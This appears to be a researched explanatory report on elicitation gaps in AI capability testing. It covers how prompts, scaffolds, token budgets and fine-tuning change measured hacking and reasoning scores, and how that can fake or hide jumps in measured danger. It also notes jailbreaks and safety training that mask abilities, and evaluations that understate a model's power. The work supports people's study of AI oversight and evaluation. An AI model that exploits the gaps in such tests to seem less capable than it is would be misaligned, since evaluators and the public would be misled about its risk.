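# Elicitation gaps and false jumps in measured AI danger

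## What is an elicitation gap, and why does it matter whether AI danger grows smoothly?

An elicitation gap is the difference between what an AI model does in a test and what the same model could do if someone drew out more of its ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives an example in *More compute, more capability*. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the test until AISI let it read and write at least 30 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

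Developers run tests like this before they release a model, and the scores help them decide which safeguards it needs. A score that is too low can lead to a release with too little protection. It can also distort the record of how fast danger is growing. If a better prompt or a larger budget later brings out the missing ability, measured danger rises suddenly even though the model hasn't changed. This is called a false jump. False jumps matter because much of current safety practice assumes that danger does not rise suddenly.

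### The levers of elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. Testers have five main ways to do this, and changing the prompt takes the least effort. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on governing the most capable models, gives the example of adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, which makes language models better at solving problems. Testers can also give the model tools. A model with a calculator, a search engine and a few worked examples does much better than the same model without them, and Anderljung and colleagues compare it to a carpenter, whose abilities also depend on the tools available.

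A scaffold is the program around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep notes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a scaffold that let the model work on long tasks for longer than its memory would otherwise allow. Once the running record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from there.

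The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write on one attempt. It is the usual measure of test-time compute, the computing power spent when a model is used rather than trained. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and solved five of the six longest hacking tasks on every attempt. It was less reliable on the sixth, but solved it on every attempt after AISI lifted the cap.

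Finally, fine-tuning is a short round of extra training on examples of one kind of task. A developer might train a general language model on labelled examples of propaganda techniques to make it good at spotting propaganda. A post-training enhancement is any improvement added after a model's main training run, whether a prompt, tool, scaffold or fine-tune.

A test therefore measures a model together with a test protocol, which is everything about the test except the model: the tasks, scaffold, tools, token budget, number of attempts, feedback and scoring. Small changes to the protocol can change a score substantially. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the feedback showed whether each answer was right, but by 9.3 points when it confirmed only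 that the answer had been saved.

A capability curve, which plots a model's score against its token budget, shows more than a single score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, AISI treats that final score as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, trace the idea of an elicitation gap to AISI, METR and Apollo Research, three organisations that evaluate models. Apollo called it the "evals gap". They argue that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out the elicitation behind it. By that standard, much of the academic literature is hard to interpret. Of the full texts they audited on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on or off.

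The size of the gap depends on how hard someone tries to close it, so it means little without a stated level of effort. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the scores particular models will reach, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". No tester can try every prompt and scaffold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on the practices of leading AI developers, deals with this by matching the effort to the attacker. Some attackers have only common tools and published tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Others could fine-tune the restrictions away, and a test meant to cover them has to include fine-tuning.

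### New training and safeguards

New ability from further large-scale training is easy to mistake for an elicitation gap when the product name stays the same. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and several may share one name. AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one scored higher and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had solved before. Someone who saw only the name might have attributed the higher score to better testing, but the model itself had changed.

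Fine-tuning blurs this boundary because it also changes the model. It counts as elicitation here when it is small compared with the main training run and mostly draws out abilities the model already has. Drawing out an existing ability is often hard to distinguish from teaching a new one.

Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities, because the model may refuse to do something it knows how to do, or a filter may block its answer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that standard safety training masks abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through basic fine-tuning or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals). Some developers therefore keep a version with fewer restrictions just for testing. If they measured that version properly and a user later breaks through the public version's safeguards, the safeguards have failed but the measurement was still sound.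 An elicitation gap appears only if the testers counted refusals as inability.

### How a pre-release assessment works

An assessment begins with a threat model, which is an account of how serious harm could happen. Developers usually write it with experts in the field. Suppose the concern is that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the experts think a lack of laboratory skill holds most novices back. The testers then choose tasks that measure help with laboratory work, run the model on them and compare its score with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. They often use the performance of human experts as the reference point. A model that scores well below it goes forward without special safeguards, while one that scores near or above it gets precautionary safeguards or a more realistic trial.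 In such a trial, novices attempt a safe stand-in for the dangerous task with and without the model's help.

Many models never get that far. If a new model scores below one that the developer has already judged safe, the Frontier Model Forum says that comparison is often enough, and mostly automated tests can produce it within days. For a model near a threshold, tests of specific dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. The results then go to whoever makes the go/no-go decision, which in some companies is someone outside the testing team.

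A high score shows that a model has an ability, provided it did not cheat or memorise the answers, but a low score shows that the ability is absent only if the elicitation was good enough to have found it. This matters because developers can use a low score to justify releasing a model without extra protection. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this argument an "inability" safety case, which holds that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

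Developers can keep a safety margin between measured ability and the threshold to cover ability not yet elicited. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, since prompting and tools often improve quickly after a launch and abilities that were out of reach may become accessible within months.

### Time horizons and doubling times

To compare models over time, evaluators often use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. AISI estimated how long each task in a set of hacking exercises would take an expert, timing people on more than a third of the tasks. Models mostly succeed on short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer, so a curve fitted to the results gives the length at which success drops to 80%. That length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's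 Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. The figure applies to tasks like these, and the time a task takes a person doesn't always match how difficult it is for a model.

The doubling time is the number of months the best models' time horizon takes to double. If the horizon today is *H* and the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon after *t* months is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at 8 months for its hacking tasks, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7. Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes just under five doublings, which would take about 39 months by the earlier estimate and about 23 by the later one. If the later estimate is right, defenders have about 16 fewer months to prepare for a model that can do a full day's hacking unaided.

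Both estimates assume a particular token budget. AISI found that one recent model's time horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. If horizons double every 4.7 months, it would take about a year of new models to make the same gain.

### Why iterative alignment needs continuity

Iterative alignment means making AI safe by finding and fixing failures in current models, then applying the lessons to the next, somewhat stronger ones. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected advanced AI to arrive in a single sudden jump. It thought the best developers could do was practice for that moment, so it at first held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers making each one safe by studying the one already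 in use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored access to a limited group. It is encouraging that the failures surfaced while OpenAI could still switch the model off, but they also show how much the existing tests had missed.

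The loop depends on continuity of danger, the claim that dangerous abilities grow in steps small enough for people to meet and study each one before the next arrives. People have to be able to learn about each generation of models from the failures of the one before. If a safeguard holds against a model that can find a single software flaw, we may still learn little about a model that can carry out a whole attack. The failures also have to come before the stronger model is in wide use. John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that humanity probably survives if people can see the problems and keep working on them, so the dangerous worlds are mostly those where the loop breaks. A sudden shift in capabilities is one way it might break.

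Shah and colleagues assume only that general abilities grow fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, data and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if those inputs grow quickly. They can accept sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Going from hopeless to reliable in one step would be too large a jump. A spike in one narrow skill worries them less, because a real attack needs many skills and weakness in the others would still limit it. The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margins have to be, and past some point they would be impractical.

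People judge whether AI danger grows smoothly largely by plotting the scores of successive models, many of them from tests run before or around release. AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. Points close to the curve suggest steady growth, and a point far above it looks like a jump. But each score has its own elicitation gap. If the gap stays in proportion from one model to the next, the trend may still be about right even though every score is too low. If it doesn't, the plot can show a jump in ability that didn't happen, or hide one that did. AISI keeps its budget at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what the newest ones can do.

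In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues warned that changes made to a model after release can cause "unaccounted-for capability jumps". They pointed to users who kept finding prompts that drew more from models than their developers had expected. They called this undiscovered ability a "capabilities overhang", a phrase borrowed from an earlier source, and recommended repeating the risk assessment whenever significant new information about a released model's abilities came to light. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper on elicitation methods, notes "numerous cases" of people drawing out hidden abilities, sometimes long after a model's release.

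Shah and colleagues think the evidence for continuity is fairly strong, but they make an exception for elicitation. Many of the academic studies behind that evidence vary only the scale of the model and keep the scaffold fixed, so they would miss jumps from better scaffolds. A company chooses when to use a new elicitation method internally, so it can test the result first. Shah and colleagues worry about outsiders discovering a method that works through ordinary paid access to a model already on the market. Whether or not that counts as a real jump in danger, a great many users would gain abilities untested for safety at about the same time.

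## How can better elicitation make smooth progress look like a jump?

Suppose the true time horizon of the best AI models, the one they would show under good elicitation, doubles every *D* months. The measured horizon is the true horizon divided by a gap factor *G*. If *G* is 4, a model with a true horizon of four hours gets a measured horizon of one hour. The shape of the measured trend then depends on how *G* changes from one model to the next.

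### Constant, widening and closing gaps

If *G* is constant, the measured horizon still doubles every *D* months but runs *D* × log2(*G*) months behind the true one, where log2(*G*) is the number of doublings that make up *G* (two for a fourfold gap). Something similar happens when evaluators require a higher success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues at METR, 2025) found that models' horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. This put the 80% horizon more than a year behind, but both horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 and 207 days.

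If the gap doubles every *K* months, the measured trend is wrong too. The true horizon gains 1/*D* doublings a month and the widening gap subtracts 1/*K*, so the measured doubling time is 1/(1/*D* − 1/*K*). If *K* is larger than *D*, the measured horizon still grows, but more slowly than the true one.

Elicitation gaps are likely to widen when testers keep their methods fixed while models improve. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, note that post-training enhancements often work only once a model is large enough. The computer scientist Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, gives the example of asking a model to reason step by step, which makes small models perform worse and large ones much better. A test without that prompt therefore greatly understates what large models can do,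 but not what small ones can. McFadyen and colleagues found that fixed token budgets can have the same effect.

In an example with invented numbers, the true horizon starts at 10 minutes and doubles every 5 months (*D* = 5). The gap, measured as the ratio of the true horizon to the measured one, starts at 1 and doubles every 15 months (*K* = 15). The formula gives a measured doubling time of 7.5 months.

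| Month | True horizon | Gap factor | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 80 minutes | 2 | 40 minutes |
| 30 | 640 minutes | 4 | 160 minutes |

In month 30 someone publishes a scaffold that closes the gap. The latest model's measured horizon doubles twice in a day, from 160 to 640 minutes. At the true rate, those two doublings took 10 months (*D* × log2(*G*)). But people who have followed only the test results think a doubling takes 7.5 months, so to them 15 months of progress seem to have happened at once.

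The jump appears because the testers used the new scaffold only on the newest model. If they reran all the older models with it, the plot would show a steady doubling every 5 months, with no jump. That would also be worrying, because it would mean progress had been faster all along than the earlier results showed.

A gap can also close gradually, as testers improve their methods a little with each model. That produces no jump but makes the measured trend steeper than the true one. With the same true doubling time of 5 months and a gap that halves every 15 months, the measured doubling time would be 3.75 months.

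*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) shows similar behaviour in a formal model of testing. True danger rises steadily on a scale from 0 to 10. The measured level is the highest one that any test detects, and tests can be more sensitive in some parts of the scale than in others. When sensitivity is the same everywhere, the measured level stays a roughly fixed distance below the true one, much like a constant *G*. In another scenario, the evaluators have hardly any working tests below level 6 but good ones above it. The shortfall grows until true danger passes 6 and then shrinks quickly, so measured danger jumps while true danger keeps rising steadily. The model assumes no false alarms, so its tests never overstate danger.

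### Which model gets the credit

A false jump is easiest to recognise when someone retests a released model. If the score rises under the same model name, and the developer hasn't switched to a new checkpoint, readers can infer that something in the testing changed.

A false jump is much harder to notice when testers adopt a better scaffold just as the next model arrives and use it only on that model. Suppose that in the invented example a new model comes out in month 35 with a true horizon of 1,280 minutes. The testers run it with the new scaffold and plot the result beside the old score of 160 minutes. The measured horizon has risen eightfold, or three doublings, in five months. One doubling came from the model and two from the scaffold, but the plot makes all three look like improvements in the model. Rerunning the older model with the new scaffold would give 640 minutes and show where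 the rise came from.

This mistake makes the latest round of training look more powerful than it was. It also hides that the older model, which may already be in wide use, is four times as capable as its published score suggests.

### How scoring enlarges a small rise

Many dangerous tasks are chains of steps, and a pass/fail test gives credit only for the whole chain. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. For a chain of 32 steps, this gives:

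| Success per step | Completes all 32 steps | Average steps before first failure | Chain length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 | 7 steps |
| 95% | 19% | 15 | 14 steps |
| 97% | 38% | 20 | 23 steps |
| 99% | 72% | 27 | 69 steps |

Suppose a better prompt raises a model's success rate per step from 90% to 97% on a 32-step task. Full completions rise about elevenfold, from roughly 3% to 38%, while the average number of steps completed only a little more than doubles. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of the chain a model can complete with probability *s* as ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the success rate per step. By that formula, the weaker prompt understated the length this model could complete by a factor of about 3.5.

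AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", also has 32 steps. With 10 million tokens per attempt, AISI found that the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model released in August 2024 to 9.8 for one released in February 2026, but no model finished the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, and completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A pass/fail score would have stayed at zero for a year and a half and then jumped to 30%.

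The steps in a real task vary in difficulty and aren't independent, so the chain calculation is only a rough guide. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord considered a constant chance of failure for each minute of work a task would take a person. That predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord has since concluded that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on.

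*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the horizon curve cannot establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as tasks whose failure rate rises. In four experiments, Zhao also had models work through a checkable task at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared. Multiplying success rates from short tests could therefore overstate how well a model does on a long attack.

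Earlier errors can also cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, although models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. But a model that notices and fixes its mistakes can complete a task even after getting several steps wrong. The exact percentages in the table will rarely hold, but a modest gain at each step can still produce a large gain in completed tasks.

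Thresholds can also exaggerate a rise. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows smoothly with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height nears one metre. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the same effect in AI tests that turn a continuous score into a pass or a fail.

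Suppose a pre-release assessment sets its capability threshold at a score of 50. A model scores 48 and is cleared for release without extra safeguards. A few weeks later, a better prompt raises its score to 52. The model is now classed as more dangerous, and a journalist could fairly report that it has crossed the threshold. But its score has risen by only four points, and a rise from 40 to 44 would have attracted no attention.

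### Artefacts of the metric and artefacts of elicitation

Researchers have argued for years about whether jumps in AI ability come from the models or from the scoring. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. Three-digit addition is a well-known example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites figures showing that models with 6 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 1% and 8% of the sums right, while a model with 175 billion got 80%.

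Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps come mainly from the choice of metric. They assume that a model's accuracy on each token improves smoothly as the model grows. If an answer is *L* tokens long and must match exactly, the score is roughly the per-token accuracy to the power *L*. This is the same as the chain calculation, with tokens as the steps.

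To test the idea, the researchers collected answers to multiplication and addition problems from four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and scored the same answers in two ways. For answers of four or five digits, scores rose sharply with model size under exact matching but improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens instead. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance on exact matching. Earlier tests had too few questions to distinguish their scores from zero.

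They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported there appeared under two metrics, exact matching and multiple-choice grading, neither of which gives partial credit. For one family of models, the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grading with a score based on the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

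Wei replies that for many tasks only the exact answer matters. If someone asks for 15 + 23, 37 is of little use, and partial credit for it would be arbitrary. Wei accepts that a smoother metric would be valuable if it predicted when the exact score would rise, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Barak also thinks that not all the jumps are a mirage, since real tasks often need every step to go right and people may not know the steps until they have solved the task. Likewise, an attack that fails at its last step may do little harm, so a sharp rise in completed attacks matters even if each step improved smoothly. Smooth progress on the steps can still give defenders some warning if they know which ones to watch.

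Other critics dispute that the underlying progress is smooth. Berti and colleagues point out that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to judge arithmetic, because a sum that is off by 7,000 may have only one wrong token. They also note that some tasks show jumps even under metrics that give partial credit. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that discontinuities remain even in single-step predictions, where there is no chain of steps to magnify a small change.

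Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared three models' scores during training with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four sets of exam questions and maths problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The turning point remained when they also scored the models on the two exam sets by the probability the models assigned to the right answer. After the turning point, the scores climbed gradually rather than leaping.

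Chance in training may explain some of the disagreement. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by a different Zhao and colleagues, who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size from different random starting points. Near the size where the ability appeared, some training runs succeeded, others failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains one large model at each size could therefore see a real jump where the average over many runs would show none.

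Pass/fail scoring seems to explain many reported jumps, but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reaches the same conclusion and cites sharp transitions within single training runs. So testers can't dismiss a jump just because pass/fail scoring would make it look larger.

Rescoring old answers can reveal a metric artefact but not an elicitation artefact. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the models' answers fixed and changed only the scoring. Anyone who suspects a metric artefact can do the same with old test records, and if partial credit turns the jump into a slope, the metric was responsible. With an elicitation artefact, the answers have changed because the model got a better prompt, a tool or more time. The old answers don't show the missing ability, so someone has to run the old model again with the same improvements.

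The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one such case as an emergent capability. Models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they grew larger. Part of that jump came from the prompt. Rescoring the answers models gave without the prompt might have revealed a few more correct digits, but not the working that led to correct sums.

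Elicitation and scoring artefacts often occur together. Better elicitation, such as a new scaffold, raises success on each step, and pass/fail scoring turns that gain into a much larger rise in completed tasks. Partial credit would shrink the jump to its proper size but wouldn't remove it, because the model does perform better with the new scaffold.

### How a widening gap hides a real acceleration

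The opposite error is false continuity, in which danger speeds up or jumps while the measured trend stays smooth. This can happen when the elicitation gap widens just as true progress speeds up. In another invented example, the true horizon has been doubling every 5 months under a constant gap, so the measured doubling time is also 5 months. A new training method then shortens the true doubling time to 3.75 months. The new models also depend more on tools and long working time, which the old test doesn't provide, so the gap starts to double every 15 months. The measured doubling time is 1/(1/3.75 − 1/15) = 5 months, so the plot shows no change.

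It would be a coincidence if the elicitation gap grew exactly as fast as capability, but weak elicitation could plausibly hide part of the growth, because the improvements that make models stronger often also let them gain more from good elicitation. AISI found that its trend for hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, so tests with the smaller budget understated the growth.

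A test can also hide a jump if its tasks are too easy. The longest task in AISI's hacking suite would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with the small token budget. A much stronger model would get almost the same score. Tests can also fall behind if dangerous ability stays low for a long time as general ability grows and then climbs steeply, a pattern Bova and colleagues describe. Evaluators who built their tests during the slow period would be unprepared for the steep one and might see no sign that their estimates were wrong.

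When better elicitation closes the gap, measured progress can appear to jump even though true progress was smooth. After 30 months in the invented example, the true horizon has grown 256-fold and the measured one 64-fold. A new scaffold then makes up the fourfold difference overnight. Someone who finds that the model is the same as the day before may wrongly conclude that nothing important has happened, when the models had been improving faster than the test showed for all 30 months.

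## How much do better prompts, scaffolds and tools add to a finished model?

Gains in published experiments have ranged from nothing measurable to a manyfold rise in score, depending mostly on where each experiment started. A model with a clumsy prompt and no tools can improve greatly with a little help. Further work has usually added little when the developer had already trained the model as an agent, which works through a task in steps using tools, and the testers already had a competent scaffold. The size of a possible false jump therefore depends on how good the original test was.

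### Step-by-step prompting

The best-known large gain was measured on models that are now long out of date. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", let it write out its working, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. They tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several calculations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. Google's PaLM gained about as much on GSM8K, rising from 12.5% to 43.0%.

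The sentence still hadn't drawn out everything the model could do. When the prompt instead contained eight examples with the reasoning written out, the GPT-3 model scored 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K.

Step-by-step prompting made little difference on problems that didn't need several steps. Scores rose from 74.6% to 78.0% on one set of easier arithmetic problems and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on another.

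The size of the gain could also depend on how the baseline prompt asked for an answer. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that require a model to connect several facts. With one wording of the request, the plain prompt scored 12.7% and step-by-step prompting scored 54.8%. With another, the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%. Step-by-step prompting therefore appeared to add 42 points or take away two, depending on the wording. Guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right, so the 12.7% probably means that the model often failed to answer in the form the scoring program expected.

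### Gains measured in training compute

A 10-point rise on a maths test and a 10-point rise on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare them, Davidson and colleagues used the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a better prompt raises the score of a model trained with compute *C* from *p* to *p*\*, and a model without that prompt would need training compute *C*′ to reach *p*\*, the gain is *C*′/*C*.

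Davidson and colleagues searched other people's results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. In one case, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model, called a verifier, picked the best. This combination beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the enhancement improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did.

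Where they had no such pair, they sometimes assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. For example, an improved way of training verifiers raised a maths score by 8 points. A model with 200 times the training compute had scored 20 points higher, so they estimated that the improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

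| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
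| Scaffold that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions, using human feedback | More than 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, so people who couldn't afford to train such a model could still afford to improve one.

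These figures date from 2023 and probably overstate the usual gain. Researchers who invent an enhancement may choose tests on which it does well. A gain can also be high simply because extra training hardly helps on that test. For one combination of fine-tuning and voting among many answers, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting when they used data from newer models.

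The measure doesn't work for many agent scaffolds, because a bare model can't browse the web or run code no matter how much it is trained. Multiplying the gains in the table is also not a safe way to estimate the combined effect of several enhancements. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them.

### Hacking scores that outsiders improved

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured. The two works the report cites for this are both weaker evidence than that sentence suggests.

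*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports solving 95% of a set of high-school-level hacking exercises, up from the 29% Google DeepMind had reported earlier that year. But DeepMind had tested Gemini 1.0, while the later study mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so both the model and the scaffold had changed.

Turtayev and colleagues' own baseline is a fairer comparison. In a basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30% of the exercises with one attempt at each and 50% with ten. That scaffold stopped the model after ten actions, showed it only the last five, and cut the result of each action to 500 characters. The model often found the hidden text that counts as a solution but ran out of turns before submitting it. They then relaxed those limits, installed more hacking software, had the model reason before each action, and had a stronger model, o1-preview, write a plan.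 With up to five attempts, this version solved 95% of the exercises.

They then removed one improvement at a time. Without the feature that made GPT-4o write its commands in a fixed format, the agent solved 8 fewer of the 85 exercises. It solved 4 fewer when they cut the limit from 30 turns to 10, and 3 fewer without the extra software. It solved only 2 fewer when GPT-4o wrote the plan instead of o1-preview, so the stronger model explains little of the rise.

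Some of the exercises may have been in GPT-4o's training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the exercises, it got nine right, though seven of those may just have been easy. Memorised answers would probably have helped in the basic scaffold too, so they are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

The other work comes from XBOW, which builds automated systems for finding security flaws. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 was about as good at hacking exercises as its older model o3, and that it could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unaided. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes how XBOW then put GPT-5 into its own platform, where specialised agents work as a team with tools designed for language models. GPT-5 passed 79% of the company's internal benchmark,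 against 55% for the mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models XBOW had used before.

That compares two sets of models in one scaffold, so it doesn't show how much the scaffold added to GPT-5. It is also a company's account of its own product. But it may be an example of false continuity. OpenAI's tests showed almost no change between o3 and GPT-5, whereas XBOW had got little benefit from o3 and found GPT-5 much better than anything it had tried. De Moor and Ziegler think one reason is that GPT-5 could write long, correct sequences of commands. A scaffold that lets a model use that skill could reveal an improvement that a simpler test misses. But the two companies used different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether that happened here.

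### When further work added little

A 2024 experiment by METR separated what a developer's post-training adds from what outsiders can add afterwards. METR tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as writing code, repairing servers and answering questions that required web research. In a basic scaffold, raw GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after training it to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on 30%. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold raised the success rate by about as much as this post-training did.

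METR then tried to improve on the 30% success rate. It added tools for browsing, editing files and organising the model's reasoning. It also trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. With these changes the success rate was 38%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one. One of them used ReAct, a method in which the model writes a thought before each action. Turtayev and colleagues had considered ReAct their most important improvement, so a scaffold's implementation details may matter more than the method it follows.

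METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't try several obvious techniques. Its estimate of the gain from OpenAI's post-training may be too high, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. METR also picked some of the tasks because a similar agent could sometimes do them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

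In February 2026 METR reported a similar test with much stronger models. Anthropic makes a coding scaffold for its own models called Claude Code, and OpenAI makes one for its models called Codex. Sceptics thought METR's time horizons must be too short because METR used general-purpose scaffolds instead. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before taking one.

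METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results to see whether any difference was more than chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, though this difference was not statistically significant either. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

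Claude Code and Codex may have lost some of their advantage because people normally use them interactively and check the work as it goes. METR's tasks have no user to reply, but GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for that scaffold, might have done better, although METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A doubling would still equal about seven months of progress at the rate Kwa and colleagues measured.

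A scaffold can also change a lot without getting better. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding scaffold, with the same Qwen model throughout. Each release had two tries at 50 real software bugs. The share fixed averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

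Chance explains part of that range. The two attempts at a bug had different outcomes about 12% of the time. By a rough calculation, that much randomness would put about 10 points between the best and worst of 35 equally good releases, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues observed 16. They also stopped every attempt after ten minutes, which may have lowered the later releases' scores, since those releases took more turns.

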